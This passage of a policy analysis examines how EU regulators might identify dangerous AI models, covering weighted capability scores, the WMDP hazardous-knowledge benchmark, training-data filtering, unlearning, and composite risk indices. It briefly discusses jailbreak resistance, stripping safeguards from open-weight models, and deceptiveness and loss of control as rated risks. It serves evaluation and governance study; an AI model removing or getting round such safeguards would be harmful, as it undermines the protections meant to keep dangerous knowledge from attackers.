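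At the extreme, a rule could require only one pass, which would make each item on the list a separate trigger. Such a rule would cover System B if the list included virology and network intrusion. With the present list, it would cover a model that is good at logic and little else, which few people would call general-purpose. A protein model would be hard to score at all, because it can't take a test of verbal comprehension.

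### One score from 33 models

In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) propose a weighted score, based on existing tests, to identify the most capable among models that are already general-purpose. In their trial, they ran 33 models on four tests: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), GPQA-diamond (science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour each), the hardest level of MATH (mathematics problems), and HumanEval (short programming tasks).

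The weights come from principal component analysis, a statistical method that looks for the combination of scores along which the models differ most. It works like this:

1. The regulator makes a table with a row for each model and a column for each test.
2. For each test, it subtracts the average score from every model's score and divides the result by a measure of how widely the scores spread. This puts hard and easy tests on the same scale.
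3. The method finds the combination of the four adjusted scores that varies most from model to model. This combination is called the first principal component, and it has a coefficient v for each test.
4. A model's score is the sum, over the four tests, of v × (x − m) / s, where x is the model's result on a test, m is the test's average and s is its spread.
5. The regulator picks a reference model, and that model's score becomes the cut-off.

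In the trial, step 4 simplifies to

Score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

with each test result between 0 and 1. GPT-4o scores 0.99, and Hobbhahn and colleagues use it as the cut-off for illustration. They note that by July 2025 a newer model would have been more realistic.

The first component accounts for 69% of the variation between models, and Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret it as general capability. It is one estimate of the general factor, the single dimension that explains most of the differences between models. After step 2, the four tests have weights of 0.264, 0.251, 0.251 and 0.233, in the order of the formula. These weights are close enough to equal that a simple average would give nearly the same ranking.

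The method gives a test a high weight if its results rise and fall with those of the other tests, regardless of how much harm the skill it measures could do. If the regulator added a test of laboratory virology, and models' results on it were unrelated to their results on everything else, the method would give it a weight close to zero, even if it measured the most dangerous skill of all. That is reasonable in a measure of general capability, but nobody can defend the weights as a judgement about risk.

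Hobbhahn and colleagues also describe a simpler version, in which every test is scored from 0 to 1 and the enforcement authority may set the weights "based on their own estimates of the importance of these benchmarks". This is the closest the three studies come to risk weights. An authority could take importance to mean danger and give more weight to the test nearest to cyber offence.

Few suitable tests would be available for dangerous domains. Under the study's selection criteria, a test should preferably measure general capabilities, not specific failures. Its questions should be public so that developers can test their own models, and it shouldn't require much more than $1,000 or three days of skilled work. A serious test of weapons skill that met any of these criteria would be hard to design, and publishing its questions might be dangerous. The study does allow hidden tests as an exception.

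To save money, Hobbhahn and colleagues add a series of screens, with illustrative thresholds. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro is exempt at once. One that scores below 40% on GPQA-diamond or below 45% on MATH is exempt at the next step, and only the remaining models take every test. In the final score, a strong result on one test can offset a weak result on another, but the screens favour the developer because a single weak result exempts the model. System B would be exempt after the general-knowledge test, before anyone had measured its programming.

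The trial also shows how fragile the measurements can be. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came third from last because it kept running out of space before it gave an answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe their data as a proof of concept with known failures. In a real scheme, a fault like this would exempt one of the models that most needed examining.

### Giving the coding test half the weight

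The published table is detailed enough to try out weights set by importance. The figures below are a new calculation from that table, not a result that Hobbhahn and colleagues report. The calculation uses the simpler version, with GPT-4o as the cut-off. In each reweighted row, one test has half the total weight and the other three share the rest equally.

| Weights | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4o (cut-off) | Models at or above the cut-off |
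|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.664 | 0.647 | 0.638 | 9 |
| Half on coding | 0.717 | 0.706 | 0.726 | 7 |
| Half on science | 0.621 | 0.581 | 0.572 | 9 |
| Half on mathematics | 0.647 | 0.633 | 0.584 | 11 |

With equal weights, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B both score above GPT-4o, so both are in the regulated class. If a regulator worried about cyber offence gives the coding test half of the total weight, both drop out of the class, even though their coding ability hasn't changed. The regulator then supervises fewer models despite trying to take the danger more seriously.

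The reversal happens because gains on some tests can offset losses on others. Compared with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash is 0.079 lower in coding and 0.051 lower in general knowledge, but 0.096 higher in science and 0.138 higher in mathematics. With equal weights, the gains add up to 0.234 and the losses to 0.130, so Gemini comes out ahead. When coding has half the total weight, it counts three times as much as each other test. The loss in coding then grows to 0.237 and the total loss to 0.288, which is more than the gains. The weights therefore determine how much a model must gain in mathematics to make up for a point lost in coding. The outcome changes even before coding reaches half the total weight. Qwen drops out at about 33%, and Gemini at about 44%.

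Giving science half the weight removes neither model. Giving mathematics half the weight keeps both and adds Mistral Large and GPT-4o-mini, although the first screen would exclude GPT-4o-mini because it scores 63% in general knowledge. If MMLU-Pro gets half the weight, Gemini, Qwen and GPT-4o score within about 0.001 of one another, a difference far too small to be meaningful.

Both models are worse than GPT-4o at programming, so a regulator who cares mostly about programming has less reason to supervise them. That is a fair defence of the coding-heavy weights if GPT-4o marks the point where danger begins. But the cut-off is GPT-4o's score, so it moves whenever the weights do. If the regulator had instead kept the cut-off at 0.638 and given coding half the weight, the class would have grown from 9 models to 16, because most models score well on HumanEval. The same weights can shrink the regulated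 class or nearly double it, depending on how the regulator defines the cut-off.

A separate trigger for coding, set at GPT-4o's score of 0.902, would cover five models, all of which the equal-weight score already covers. The trigger adds nothing in these data because the models that score highest in coding also do well on the other tests. The one apparent specialist in the table is QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, which scores 0.805 in coding and less than 0.03 on each of the other tests, but the gap is probably due to another testing failure.

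The example is only limited evidence because all these models are old and several results are unreliable. HumanEval is only a rough stand-in for cyber skill, since completing a short function is very different from breaking into a hospital's network, and GPQA-diamond mixes biology with physics and chemistry.

Hobbhahn and colleagues have evidence that their ranking is stable. When they left out the coding test, about 18 of the 528 pairs of models changed order. When they calculated the weights from only three of the 33 models, the ranking still resembled the original. But a law uses only the comparison between each model and the cut-off, and a handful of swaps near the cut-off can change who has legal duties.

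They recommend reviewing the tests, the cut-off and the procedures every six months, and raising the cut-off as the best models improve. Risk weights would need the same reviews. Each review would give companies near the cut-off a chance to argue for a different weight, and the table shows roughly how much they could gain.

### Vanschoren's dual trigger

Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, argues that no general capability score is enough, however it is weighted. A model well behind the frontier can still be good at helping with a cyberattack, and a highly capable model isn't necessarily risky. Vanschoren, who also co-wrote the study with Hobbhahn, would keep a capability score and add tests for particular harms.

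He takes the harms from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, a set of commitments by which developers can show that they meet the Act's requirements. The Code names four risks that a developer must always assess once its model has systemic risk:

- Cyber offence is the risk that a model enables large, sophisticated attacks on computer systems.
- The CBRN risk is that a model lowers the barriers to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents.
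- Harmful manipulation means distorting people's behaviour in a targeted way, with serious harm on a large scale.
- Loss of control means that people can no longer oversee or control an autonomous model.

Three of the four domains usually proposed for extra weight appear here in some form (persuasion as manipulation), but AI research has no entry of its own.

The Act and the Code already form a two-stage rule. The Act screens for general capability, mostly by compute, and the Code then requires an assessment of named dangers in the models this selects. Vanschoren proposes a two-tier system in which tests for named dangers would influence which models are regulated.

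In Tier 1, every general-purpose model takes a fairly cheap set of capability tests, like those Hobbhahn and colleagues designed. It also takes quick tests for manipulation and loss of control, which might be simulated chats with users. A model that scores below the capability cut-off and shows no warning signs of those two risks is generally exempt from further testing.

Models above the cut-off go to Tier 2, where they undergo more demanding tests for specific dangers such as CBRN, cyber offence and manipulation. A model intended for use in a high-risk domain also goes to Tier 2, however low its general capability. Vanschoren's examples of such domains are medical diagnosis and critical infrastructure.

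Only the exception could catch a specialist, and it is narrower than it looks. Models used in medicine and infrastructure hurt people when they make mistakes, but a hacking model does harm because it is competent. System B would fail the capability test in Tier 1, which doesn't check for cyber offence, and would reach Tier 2 only if officials counted its intended use as high-risk. Its developer could describe it as a tool for finding bugs. The exception would work better if it depended on what a model can do, but finding that out requires the tests that the tiers are meant to avoid.

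The order of the tests is also odd. Vanschoren describes tests for manipulation and loss of control as being at an early stage and considers cyber testing quite mature. Yet Tier 1 tests every model for manipulation and loss of control, and leaves cyber offence to Tier 2. Adding a quick cyber test for every model would be an easy improvement.

He acknowledges that tests for specific harms are still in development and that many cover only a narrow aspect of a risk. Some use questions written by language models, which can make the tests unreliable, and there are few common standards. He recommends funding better tests and having a group of experts review them regularly. That is sound advice, but for now the trigger still lacks a dependable measurement. A regulator might reasonably use today's tests to decide which models deserve a closer look, and wait before attaching automatic duties to a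 particular score.

Some of these tests measure whether a model tends to behave harmfully rather than what it can do, so Vanschoren calls them a "propensity filter". One of his examples, AILuminate, measures how well a model resists prompts that try to draw out dangerous or illegal answers. A model with expert knowledge of pathogens could do well on such a test by refusing to answer, but it would still have that knowledge if someone later removed its safeguards. A capability test is therefore more useful than a refusal test as a trigger for deciding which models need safeguards.

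It is also unclear how the two triggers combine. Vanschoren recommends classifying models by "a combination of" general capabilities and harmful tendencies. If either were enough, the tests for harm would be separate triggers, at least among general-purpose models. If both were required, the regulated class would be smaller than under a capability score alone, and a developer could take its model out of that class by training it to refuse harmful requests. His argument that weaker models can be dangerous makes sense only if either is enough.

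### What the Commission has adopted

By late July 2026 the Commission had put none of the three designs into the Act. The official text of 27 July 2026, which includes that summer's Digital Omnibus amendments, keeps the Article 51 presumption at 10^25 FLOP. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists five sets of Commission guidelines up to that month, including a May 2026 draft on high-risk AI systems, which the Act regulates separately according to their use. Only the July 2025 guidelines are about general-purpose models, and they rely on compute and language.

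The Commission could go further without a new law. Under Article 51, it must adopt delegated acts (detailed rules that a law authorises it to make) to change the thresholds or add benchmarks when needed to keep up with the state of the art. That would be a natural way to introduce a capability score like the one Hobbhahn and colleagues propose. Risk weights would be harder to justify because the power refers to technical progress, not new threats. But *Recital 111* describes suitable benchmarks as strong predictors of generality, capabilities and "associated systemic risk", so the Commission would have an argument for counting danger too.

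The Commission could use Vanschoren's tests in decisions about individual models. If a model below 10^25 FLOP did alarmingly well on a cyber test, the Commission could cite the result as a reason to designate it, without needing an automatic cut-off. But both routes apply only to general-purpose models. Neither a better score nor a second trigger would affect a protein-design model that the Commission doesn't accept as general-purpose, unless legislators amended Article 51.

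## The WMDP test: hazardous knowledge, proxies and double-counting

Vanschoren's second trigger needs tests for particular dangers, and so would any risk weight on biology or cyber offence. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a widely used public test made up of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark* because companies and governments kept their own danger tests private, leaving outside researchers with few tests they could use. They also wanted to check "unlearning", the removal of chosen knowledge from a trained model. Researchers still use WMDP for that purpose, as in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026).

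### What the questions cover

The test has 4,157 questions, according to the revised version of the paper, and they cost over $200,000 to develop. Each has four possible answers, so random guessing scores 25%. Academics and technical consultants first described how a language model might help an attacker at each stage of an attack, then wrote questions about the knowledge involved.

| Part | Questions | Share of the total | Broad topics |
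|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,520 | 36.6% | history of biological weapons, virology, genetic engineering |
| Cyber | 2,225 | 53.5% | studying a target, analysing code and network traffic, using common attack tools |
| Chemistry | 412 | 9.9% | obtaining, making, transporting and using chemical weapons and explosives |

If someone reports a single accuracy for the whole set, each domain is weighted by its number of questions. Cyber then counts more than five times as much as chemistry, although nobody has argued that it is five times as dangerous. Li and colleagues avoid this by reporting each domain separately.

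Questions about the most dangerous knowledge would themselves help attackers, so Li and colleagues wrote questions about knowledge close to it. They sort knowledge into three levels: ordinary textbook material, expert material closely related to hazardous knowledge, and the hazardous knowledge itself. WMDP covers only the middle level. Experts removed any question they considered sensitive, two more experts checked every question in biology and chemistry, and lawyers reviewed the set under US export controls.

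WMDP therefore uses its questions as a proxy for more hazardous knowledge, and knowledge as a proxy for the ability to do harm. There is some evidence for the first proxy. Li and colleagues held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and found that two models scored about the same on these as on the published ones. Similar scores alone would be weak evidence, since a capable model might do well on both sets. But the scores also stayed close after unlearning, which lowered both while leaving most general knowledge in place. This is better evidence that the two sets measure the same thing, though it comes from only two models and one domain.

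The second step is weaker. Li and colleagues note that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while one with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into a working plan. So a regulator could more safely use a low WMDP score to exempt a model than a high score to restrict one, provided users can't easily supply the missing knowledge.

### How closely the scores follow general capability

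Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined whether tests of AI safety measure anything other than general ability. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests, including mathematics, medicine and common sense. They used principal component analysis, as Hobbhahn and colleagues did for their European proposal, to turn these results into one capability score per model, which accounts for about 71% of the variation between the models. They then compared the models' capability ranking with their WMDP ranking using a Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

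| Part of WMDP | Correlation with general capability | Correlation with training compute | Variation that capability leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.875 | 0.911 | 23% |
| Chemistry | 0.811 | 0.830 | 34% |
| Cyber | 0.860 | 0.857 | 26% |

Ren and colleagues print these correlations with a minus sign because they count a lower WMDP score as safer. The last column is a new calculation, 1 minus the square of the first correlation. It gives the share of the variation in the WMDP ranking that the capability ranking doesn't account for.

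These figures are high compared with GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, which has a correlation of 0.777 with the same capability score. The biology part of WMDP thus correlates more closely with general capability than an ordinary science test does. If a designer added WMDP to a breadth measure with a large risk weight, that weight would mostly go to general capability, and the ranking of models might hardly change.

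The correlations may be lower among the models regulators care about. The study's models ranged from half a billion parameters to 70 billion or more, and almost any test of knowledge will separate models that differ so much in size. A legal cut-off has to separate similar models, where the remaining quarter or so of the variation matters much more.

Ren and colleagues regard WMDP as a good safety test. They worry that companies will present ordinary gains in capability as progress in safety, and a company can't do that with WMDP because more capable models tend to look more dangerous on it. This is a good reason to use the test as a target for safety research, but it doesn't justify adding the score to a measure that already includes general capability.

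Exam technique may also account for some of the correlation. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. With a cut-off of 0.5, that strategy would nearly count as competence. Even if a regulator rescaled the scores so that random guessing counted as zero, choosing the longest answer would still score 0.28.

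### Removing biology from the training data

The correlation between hazardous knowledge and general capability could arise because a model can't become generally capable without learning dangerous biology, or because developers train their models on much the same text. O'Brien and colleagues tested these explanations by changing the training text.

The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. An automatic filter searched the training documents for keywords related to biological threats. Any document with at least two of them went to a small language model, which checked whether it contained such knowledge. This two-stage filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document the keywords caught, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and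 9.4% in the final phase.

To reduce the role of exam technique, O'Brien and colleagues used two harder versions of the biology test. One kept only the 868 questions that other models could not guess from the answers alone. The other, with 1,076 questions, measured the probability the model assigned to each answer without showing it the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second version. They showed no noticeable loss on tests of common sense, reading or general knowledge outside biology. They also withstood an attempt to teach them the missing biology with about 300 million tokens of relevant text.

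This is good evidence that hazardous knowledge can vary separately from general ability, because the researchers changed one thing and measured the effect, whereas Ren and colleagues compared existing models. Unlearning after training gives similar but messier results. Li and colleagues reduced the biology accuracy of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its score on MMLU, a broad exam in 57 subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But the method also removed much of the model's knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which students and defenders need.

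The filtering experiment used small models, so it doesn't show whether a far larger model would work out the missing facts from the rest of its training. O'Brien and colleagues also stopped training their unfiltered model once it reached 50% on the public biology test, only four points more than always picking the longest answer would score, so there was little expert knowledge to remove.

The other limit is that a user can supply the missing knowledge. The filtered models did well on an "open-book" test of 1,000 questions, in which the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the passage, a person could too, so the model adds little. That seems right for a single fact, but it is less convincing if the hard part is combining many papers, because general ability helps with that and the filter leaves general ability intact.

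Outside biology, the filtered model is as broad as the unfiltered one, so a rule based on general capability treats them almost alike and gives the developer no credit for filtering. A separate biology trigger would distinguish them, but if it relied on a closed-book test, it might exempt a model that is still useful to someone who supplies their own documents. Testing the model both with and without documents would be sensible.

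### Harmless-looking tests of dangerous skill

Proxies can also mislead in the opposite direction, when a seemingly harmless test predicts a dangerous skill. Programming is the clearest example. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used only results from simple tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming to predict how well models act as agents, which means carrying out multi-step tasks with tools. Using data from models weaker than GPT-3.5, they accurately predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent, and programming skill contributed most to the prediction.

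Ruan and colleagues did not test cyberattacks. But attacking a network is also a long task that involves tools, so a model's score on short programming exercises probably gives some indication of how well it could do it. A designer who gives cyber offence a heavy weight and software none may find that software scores provide much the same information. The amount of overlap depends on the model, because an attacker also needs to know about systems and their weaknesses.

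The 2025 Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting failed experiments, but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Many of the skills it measures would be as useful to a vaccine developer as to an attacker. Novices lack these skills and can't easily get them from a textbook, so the test comes closer than WMDP to measuring what might hold an attacker back.

The full test has 279 questions, 172 of which require images. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the other 107 to test a new model called Beam. Human experts scored 21.1% on these, and the report places Beam among the highest-performing models. The low human score shows that the questions are hard, but the report describes the result as a sign of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out a biological attack. It also warns that the text-only result doesn't apply to the whole test.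 A law that used the test as a trigger would have to specify which version it meant, since the text questions make up less than 40% of the total.

The same report also uses the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which has similar laboratory questions about pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use in weapons. A model's results on this test and on a general virology test may well be close, even though this one looks more dangerous, because someone who can find the fault in one kind of experiment can often do so in another. A weighted score that included both as separate domains would probably count much of the same skill twice.

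### Danger in the tests that developers publish

Regulators might hope to use the results that developers already publish instead of special danger tests. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, examined how well six well-known tests, with 194,955 questions in total, cover the EU's Code of Practice. A language model labelled every question with the capabilities and behavioural tendencies that the Code lists. Its labels agreed well with those of experts on a sample of 597 questions.

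| Capability in the Code's detailed list | Questions |
|---|---|
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving people | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| CBRN capabilities | 17 |
| Automated AI research and development | 0 |

Unlike the Code's four main risks, this longer list includes AI research. No question covers self-replication or evading human oversight either. Cyber offence and CBRN together account for 48 questions, or about one in 4,000.

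Prandi and colleagues also group the capabilities and tendencies under the Code's four risks. By that count, 88.2% of the questions relate to harmful manipulation, 1.7% to CBRN, 0.8% to cyber offence and 0.4% to loss of control. The manipulation figure is misleading because most of those questions are about invented facts and social bias. Only 0.3% of all questions directly concern manipulation, persuasion or deception.

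The study doesn't show that developers have no tests for dangerous capabilities. Prandi and colleagues excluded ordinary programming tests, and none of the six tests they included specialises in dangerous capabilities as WMDP does. They also could not count companies' private evaluations. Counting questions is crude too, because 107 hard virology questions may reveal more about a model than thousands of easy biology questions.

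A test also does not need questions about weapons to predict results on them. Only 16 of the 115,700 questions that MMLU contributed to the study concern CBRN, yet MMLU is one of the 12 tests used to calculate the capability score that agrees closely with WMDP's biology results. The prediction works for models trained in the usual way but fails for filtered or specialist models. Those are the cases where a separate danger test adds information, so the gap that Prandi and colleagues found is still worth filling.

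### The general factor and what remains

The general factor that Hobbhahn and colleagues estimated from four tests also appears in larger collections, though how much variation it explains depends on the models and tests included. Ruan and colleagues found that it explains nearly 80% of the variation among 77 models. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a later analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI, used newer and more varied tests and found that it explains only about half.

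Epoch AI used the data behind an index that combines 39 tests. The first component gives positive and fairly similar weights to tests as different as science questions, programming and mathematics, much like the near-equal weights in the European study. The second component is only borderline significant. Models score high on it if they are good at operating computers and doing office tasks but bad at vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models are all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The remaining components look like noise. Epoch AI had to use results from similar models to fill in missing ones, which could make the data look somewhat simpler than they are.

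Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single ability underlies all the tests, so a developer who improves it raises scores on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything. Both worlds would produce nearly the same table of scores. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models did not also become exceptional at mathematics.

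The choice of rule depends heavily on which explanation is right. If the deep explanation holds, specialists like System B from the worked example would be rare, and a plain breadth measure would catch most dangerous models. If the contingent one holds, a developer could build System B at will, so a rule could not rely on correlations in past data for protection. The filtering experiment supports the contingent explanation for biological knowledge. It doesn't settle the question for reasoning, which the filter didn't target, and the answer may well differ between abilities.

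Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, suspects that the dominant factor is largely a proxy for model size. Kearns's alternative lets size influence several distinct capabilities, which in turn influence test scores. This fits results from a large public leaderboard better than the usual factor analysis, and it removes the dominant factor. If Kearns is right, the dominant factor is not a single skill, and a regulator should be careful about treating it as one.

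### The arithmetic of double-counting

Whatever its cause, correlation between domains changes how much each of them matters in a weighted score. Suppose the weights add up to 1, so that S is the sum of each domain's score x times its weight w. The variance of S measures how widely models differ in their total, and it splits exactly into one part per domain:

Var(S) = w₁Cov(x₁, S) + w₂Cov(x₂, S) + … + wₙCov(xₙ, S)

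Here Cov(xᵢ, S) is the covariance, which measures how far the score in domain i and the total rise and fall together. Dividing by Var(S) gives each domain's share of the influence on the differences between models:

Influence of domain i = wᵢCov(xᵢ, S) / Var(S)

The shares add up to 100%. A domain's influence exceeds its weight if models that do well in it also tend to do well in other domains.

A generality score might cover five domains (software, cyber offence, AI research, biology and persuasion), each with a weight of 0.2 and a variance of 1. The first three all involve programming, so we assume they correlate at 0.8 with one another. We assume every other pair correlates at 0.3.

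1. For each of the three coding domains, the covariance with S is 0.2 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.3), or 0.64.
2. For biology and for persuasion, it is 0.2 × (1 + 4 × 0.3), or 0.44.
3. The variance of S is 0.2 × (3 × 0.64 + 2 × 0.44), or 0.56.
4. Each coding domain has an influence of 0.2 × 0.64 / 0.56, or 22.9%, and each of the others has 15.7%.

The three coding domains hold 60% of the weight but 69% of the influence. Risk weights do not cure this. If the designer doubles the weight of every domain except software, the results are:

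| Domain | Weight when equal | Influence | Weight after doubling | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 20% | 23% | 11% | 12% |
| Cyber offence | 20% | 23% | 22% | 25% |
| AI research | 20% | 23% | 22% | 25% |
| Biology | 20% | 16% | 22% | 19% |
| Persuasion | 20% | 16% | 22% | 19% |

Cyber offence and biology now have the same risk weight, but cyber offence has about a third more influence on the measure. If a legislature had declared the two equally dangerous, the measure would not reflect that.

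Influence also depends on how widely scores vary. If the spread of biology scores shrinks to a tenth of that in other domains while the correlations stay the same, biology's influence under equal weights falls from 16% to about 1%. This could easily happen with an old multiple-choice test once almost all models score near the top. Biology would still have a 20% weight in the law, but it would do almost nothing to distinguish one model from another.

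Double-counting is sometimes appropriate, however. If programming skill makes a model dangerous through both cyberattacks and faster AI research, a measure of expected harm should count both. The correlation alone doesn't show whether the skill's extra weight is justified. In the example, it would be hard to justify for ordinary software, which is on the list to measure breadth but adds more weight to the same skill.

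### Merging, subtracting and testing directly

The simplest remedy is to merge overlapping domains. If the designer averages the three coding domains into one and gives it the same weight as biology and persuasion each have, coding has about a third of the influence. But merging can hide a system's strength in a single domain. With the original five domains and equal weights, System B, which scores 0.95 in cyber offence and 0.2 elsewhere, scores 0.35 overall. After the merger, its coding score is only 0.45 and its overall score falls to 0.28. The designer could use the highest of the three coding scores instead of their average, but then an ordinary programming assistant would score as highly as a hacking tool.

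Merging domains also requires deciding how much overlap is too much. A regulator who merges every pair with a correlation above 0.8 may have to undo some of those mergers when the next generation of models changes the correlations.

A more ambitious remedy is to weight only what the general factor leaves unexplained. The designer estimates how well a model of a given general capability g usually does in a dangerous domain, and counts only the difference between its actual score x and that expected score:

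Residual = x − (a + b × g)

The numbers a and b come from fitting a straight line to the results of many models. A model that is unusually good at biology for its general level has a positive residual, so the method works well for finding specialists. It would also reveal filtering, because a filtered model would score below the line.

But the residual can give absurd results as a measure of danger. Suppose a leading model scores 0.9 in biology, exactly as the line predicts, while a small model scores 0.6 against a prediction of 0.35. The leading model's residual is 0 and the small model's is 0.25, yet the leading model knows more biology and is probably better at using it. An attacker can use that knowledge whether or not the line predicted it. If the general factor is mostly a matter of size, as Kearns suspects, subtracting it leaves out the danger that comes from making models larger.

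The residual is also noisy. For the biology part of WMDP, general capability leaves only about 23% of the variation in scores unexplained. If a tenth of the total variation is measurement error, that error makes up more than two fifths of the residual. A rule that multiplied the residual by a large risk weight would multiply the error by the same amount, so residuals are better suited to choosing which models to examine more closely than to deciding which ones have legal duties.

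The last remedy is to test the dangerous task itself, for example by having a model attack a copy of a network or complete a real research project. This avoids most of the trouble with proxies because it measures the ability directly rather than something correlated with it, but it is much more expensive than a multiple-choice exam. In biology, the nearest equivalent is a trial in which novices do laboratory work with and without a model's help. Researchers can't let them make an actual weapon, so even this trial has to use a substitute task.

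Li and colleagues add that direct tests usually cover only a few specific scenarios, so a model that fails them may still be dangerous in others. A broad knowledge test is weaker evidence about any one attack but covers more of them. Every model could take a cheap knowledge test, with and without access to documents, and those that do well could then take a direct test.

Direct tests would not by themselves end double-counting, because a model that programs well would still tend to do well in both cyber offence and AI research. This becomes a problem when the scores are added together. If each domain has a separate trigger, one underlying skill may set off two triggers and require the developer to apply two sets of safeguards, but a high score in programming can't make the biology result count for less.

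## Indices that combine several dangers in one number

Some researchers add danger scores together so that officials can use a single figure to compare many models quickly and follow them from year to year. Of the three published schemes examined here, one is a proposal for regulators, and the other two are public ratings of existing models.

### Watson's thirteen factors

Watson (2025) argues in *Beyond Compute* that training compute is too narrow a basis for regulation. Developers can make a finished model far more useful without increasing its training compute, either by letting it attempt a problem hundreds of times or by adding scaffolding, which is external software that steers the model through planning and checking its work. Watson instead proposes a weighted score of 13 factors, each rated on a scale such as 0 to 10.

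She gives no source for the weights, no cut-off and no worked example, so the last two columns of the table contain invented scores for two imaginary systems. One is a large assistant that runs only on its developer's servers, and the other is a small hacking tool that anyone can download.

| Factor | Weight | Assistant | Hacking tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 7% | 9 | 2 |
| Architecture and size | 7% | 9 | 2 |
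| Algorithmic efficiency | 9% | 7 | 6 |
| Training data | 4% | 9 | 4 |
| Emergent capabilities (including benchmark results) | 11% | 8 | 2 |
| Autonomy and agency | 11% | 6 | 7 |
| Novel architectures and hardware | 7% | 4 | 1 |
| Scaffolding and tool use | 4% | 8 | 8 |
| Compute needed to run the system | 9% | 8 | 2 |
| Value alignment | 8% | 5 | 5 |
| Deceptiveness | 8% | 3 | 3 |
| Distributed training | 6% | 1 | 1 |
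| Open-source availability | 9% | 0 | 10 |
| **Total** | **100%** | **5.81** | **4.14** |

With a cut-off of 5, a law based on this score would cover the assistant but not the hacking tool. If a regulator tripled the weight of open-source availability from 9 to 27 and divided by the new total of 118, the assistant would fall to 4.92 and the hacking tool would rise to 5.03, so the law would cover only the tool. This apparent improvement would occur because people can download the tool, and a free tax program with the same profile would rise just as much.

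Most of Watson's factors describe how developers built a system or how far it could spread. None of them is biology, chemistry, cyber offence or persuasion, so the question of whether to count chemistry and biology as one domain or two doesn't arise. These domains could affect the score only through the benchmark results under emergent capabilities. If a regulator scored that factor as the average of ten benchmarks, one of them on biology, a model that went from zero to full marks in biology would gain 1 point on the factor and 0.11 points overall. The score has no good place to record the dangers of specialised systems, though Watson points out that biological design tools need far less compute than advanced language models and that specialised systems for cyberattacks don't need broad reasoning.

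Some of the factors also overlap. The scheme gives separate weights to training compute, model size and the amount of data, which together make up 18% of the total. Because compute depends largely on the other two, much of that 18% counts the same thing more than once.

It is also unclear whether safeguards raise or lower the score. Watson describes value alignment as how well a system's goals match human values, including its compliance with safety protocols. Taken literally, this description means that perfect alignment adds 0.8 points, as much as extreme deceptiveness does. She may have meant regulators to reverse the scale, so that good alignment would partly offset capability. Both imaginary systems score 5 on this factor so that the example doesn't depend on which reading is correct.

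Unlike the other two schemes, the list counts open release. This is a strength because whether users can download a model affects how long its safeguards will last.

### Concordia AI's four risk indices

Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in China, runs a platform that monitors models from 15 developers around the world. A summary of its first report, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, covers the third quarter of 2025. The platform reports a separate Risk Index for each of its four domains (cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control), so a low chemical risk can't offset a high biological one.

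Over the previous year, the highest Risk Index of any model rose 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry, 31% in cyber offence and 50% in loss of control. On SOSBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful scientific requests, 30% of models refused more than 80% of the chemistry requests, but only 15% did so in biology. A regulator who saw one figure for both sciences would have missed that risk was rising faster in biology and that safeguards there were weaker.

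The summary doesn't give the formula for the indices, but its results make it fairly clear that each one reflects safeguards as well as capability. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had low Risk Indices in all four domains, though they were among the most capable. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, beat human experts on a test about planning cloning experiments, and GPT-5 came close to them at interpreting DNA and protein sequences. Both families also did well at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

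An offset of this kind is reasonable if the aim is to describe the risk from a model as its developer currently offers it. But it can make very different models look alike. Suppose, purely for illustration, that

Risk = capability × (1 − safety)

with both scores between 0 and 1. A model with a capability of 0.9 and a safety score of 0.8 has a risk of 0.18. So does a weak model with a capability of 0.3 and a safety score of 0.4. If somebody removes the safeguards from both, their risks become 0.9 and 0.3. The first model needs strong protection against theft and tampering, which the second hardly needs.

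The difference matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* found that they are generally about as capable and safe as proprietary models. The developer of a proprietary model can maintain and repair its safeguards, but a good refusal rate in an open-weight model doesn't guarantee that copies modified by users will also refuse.

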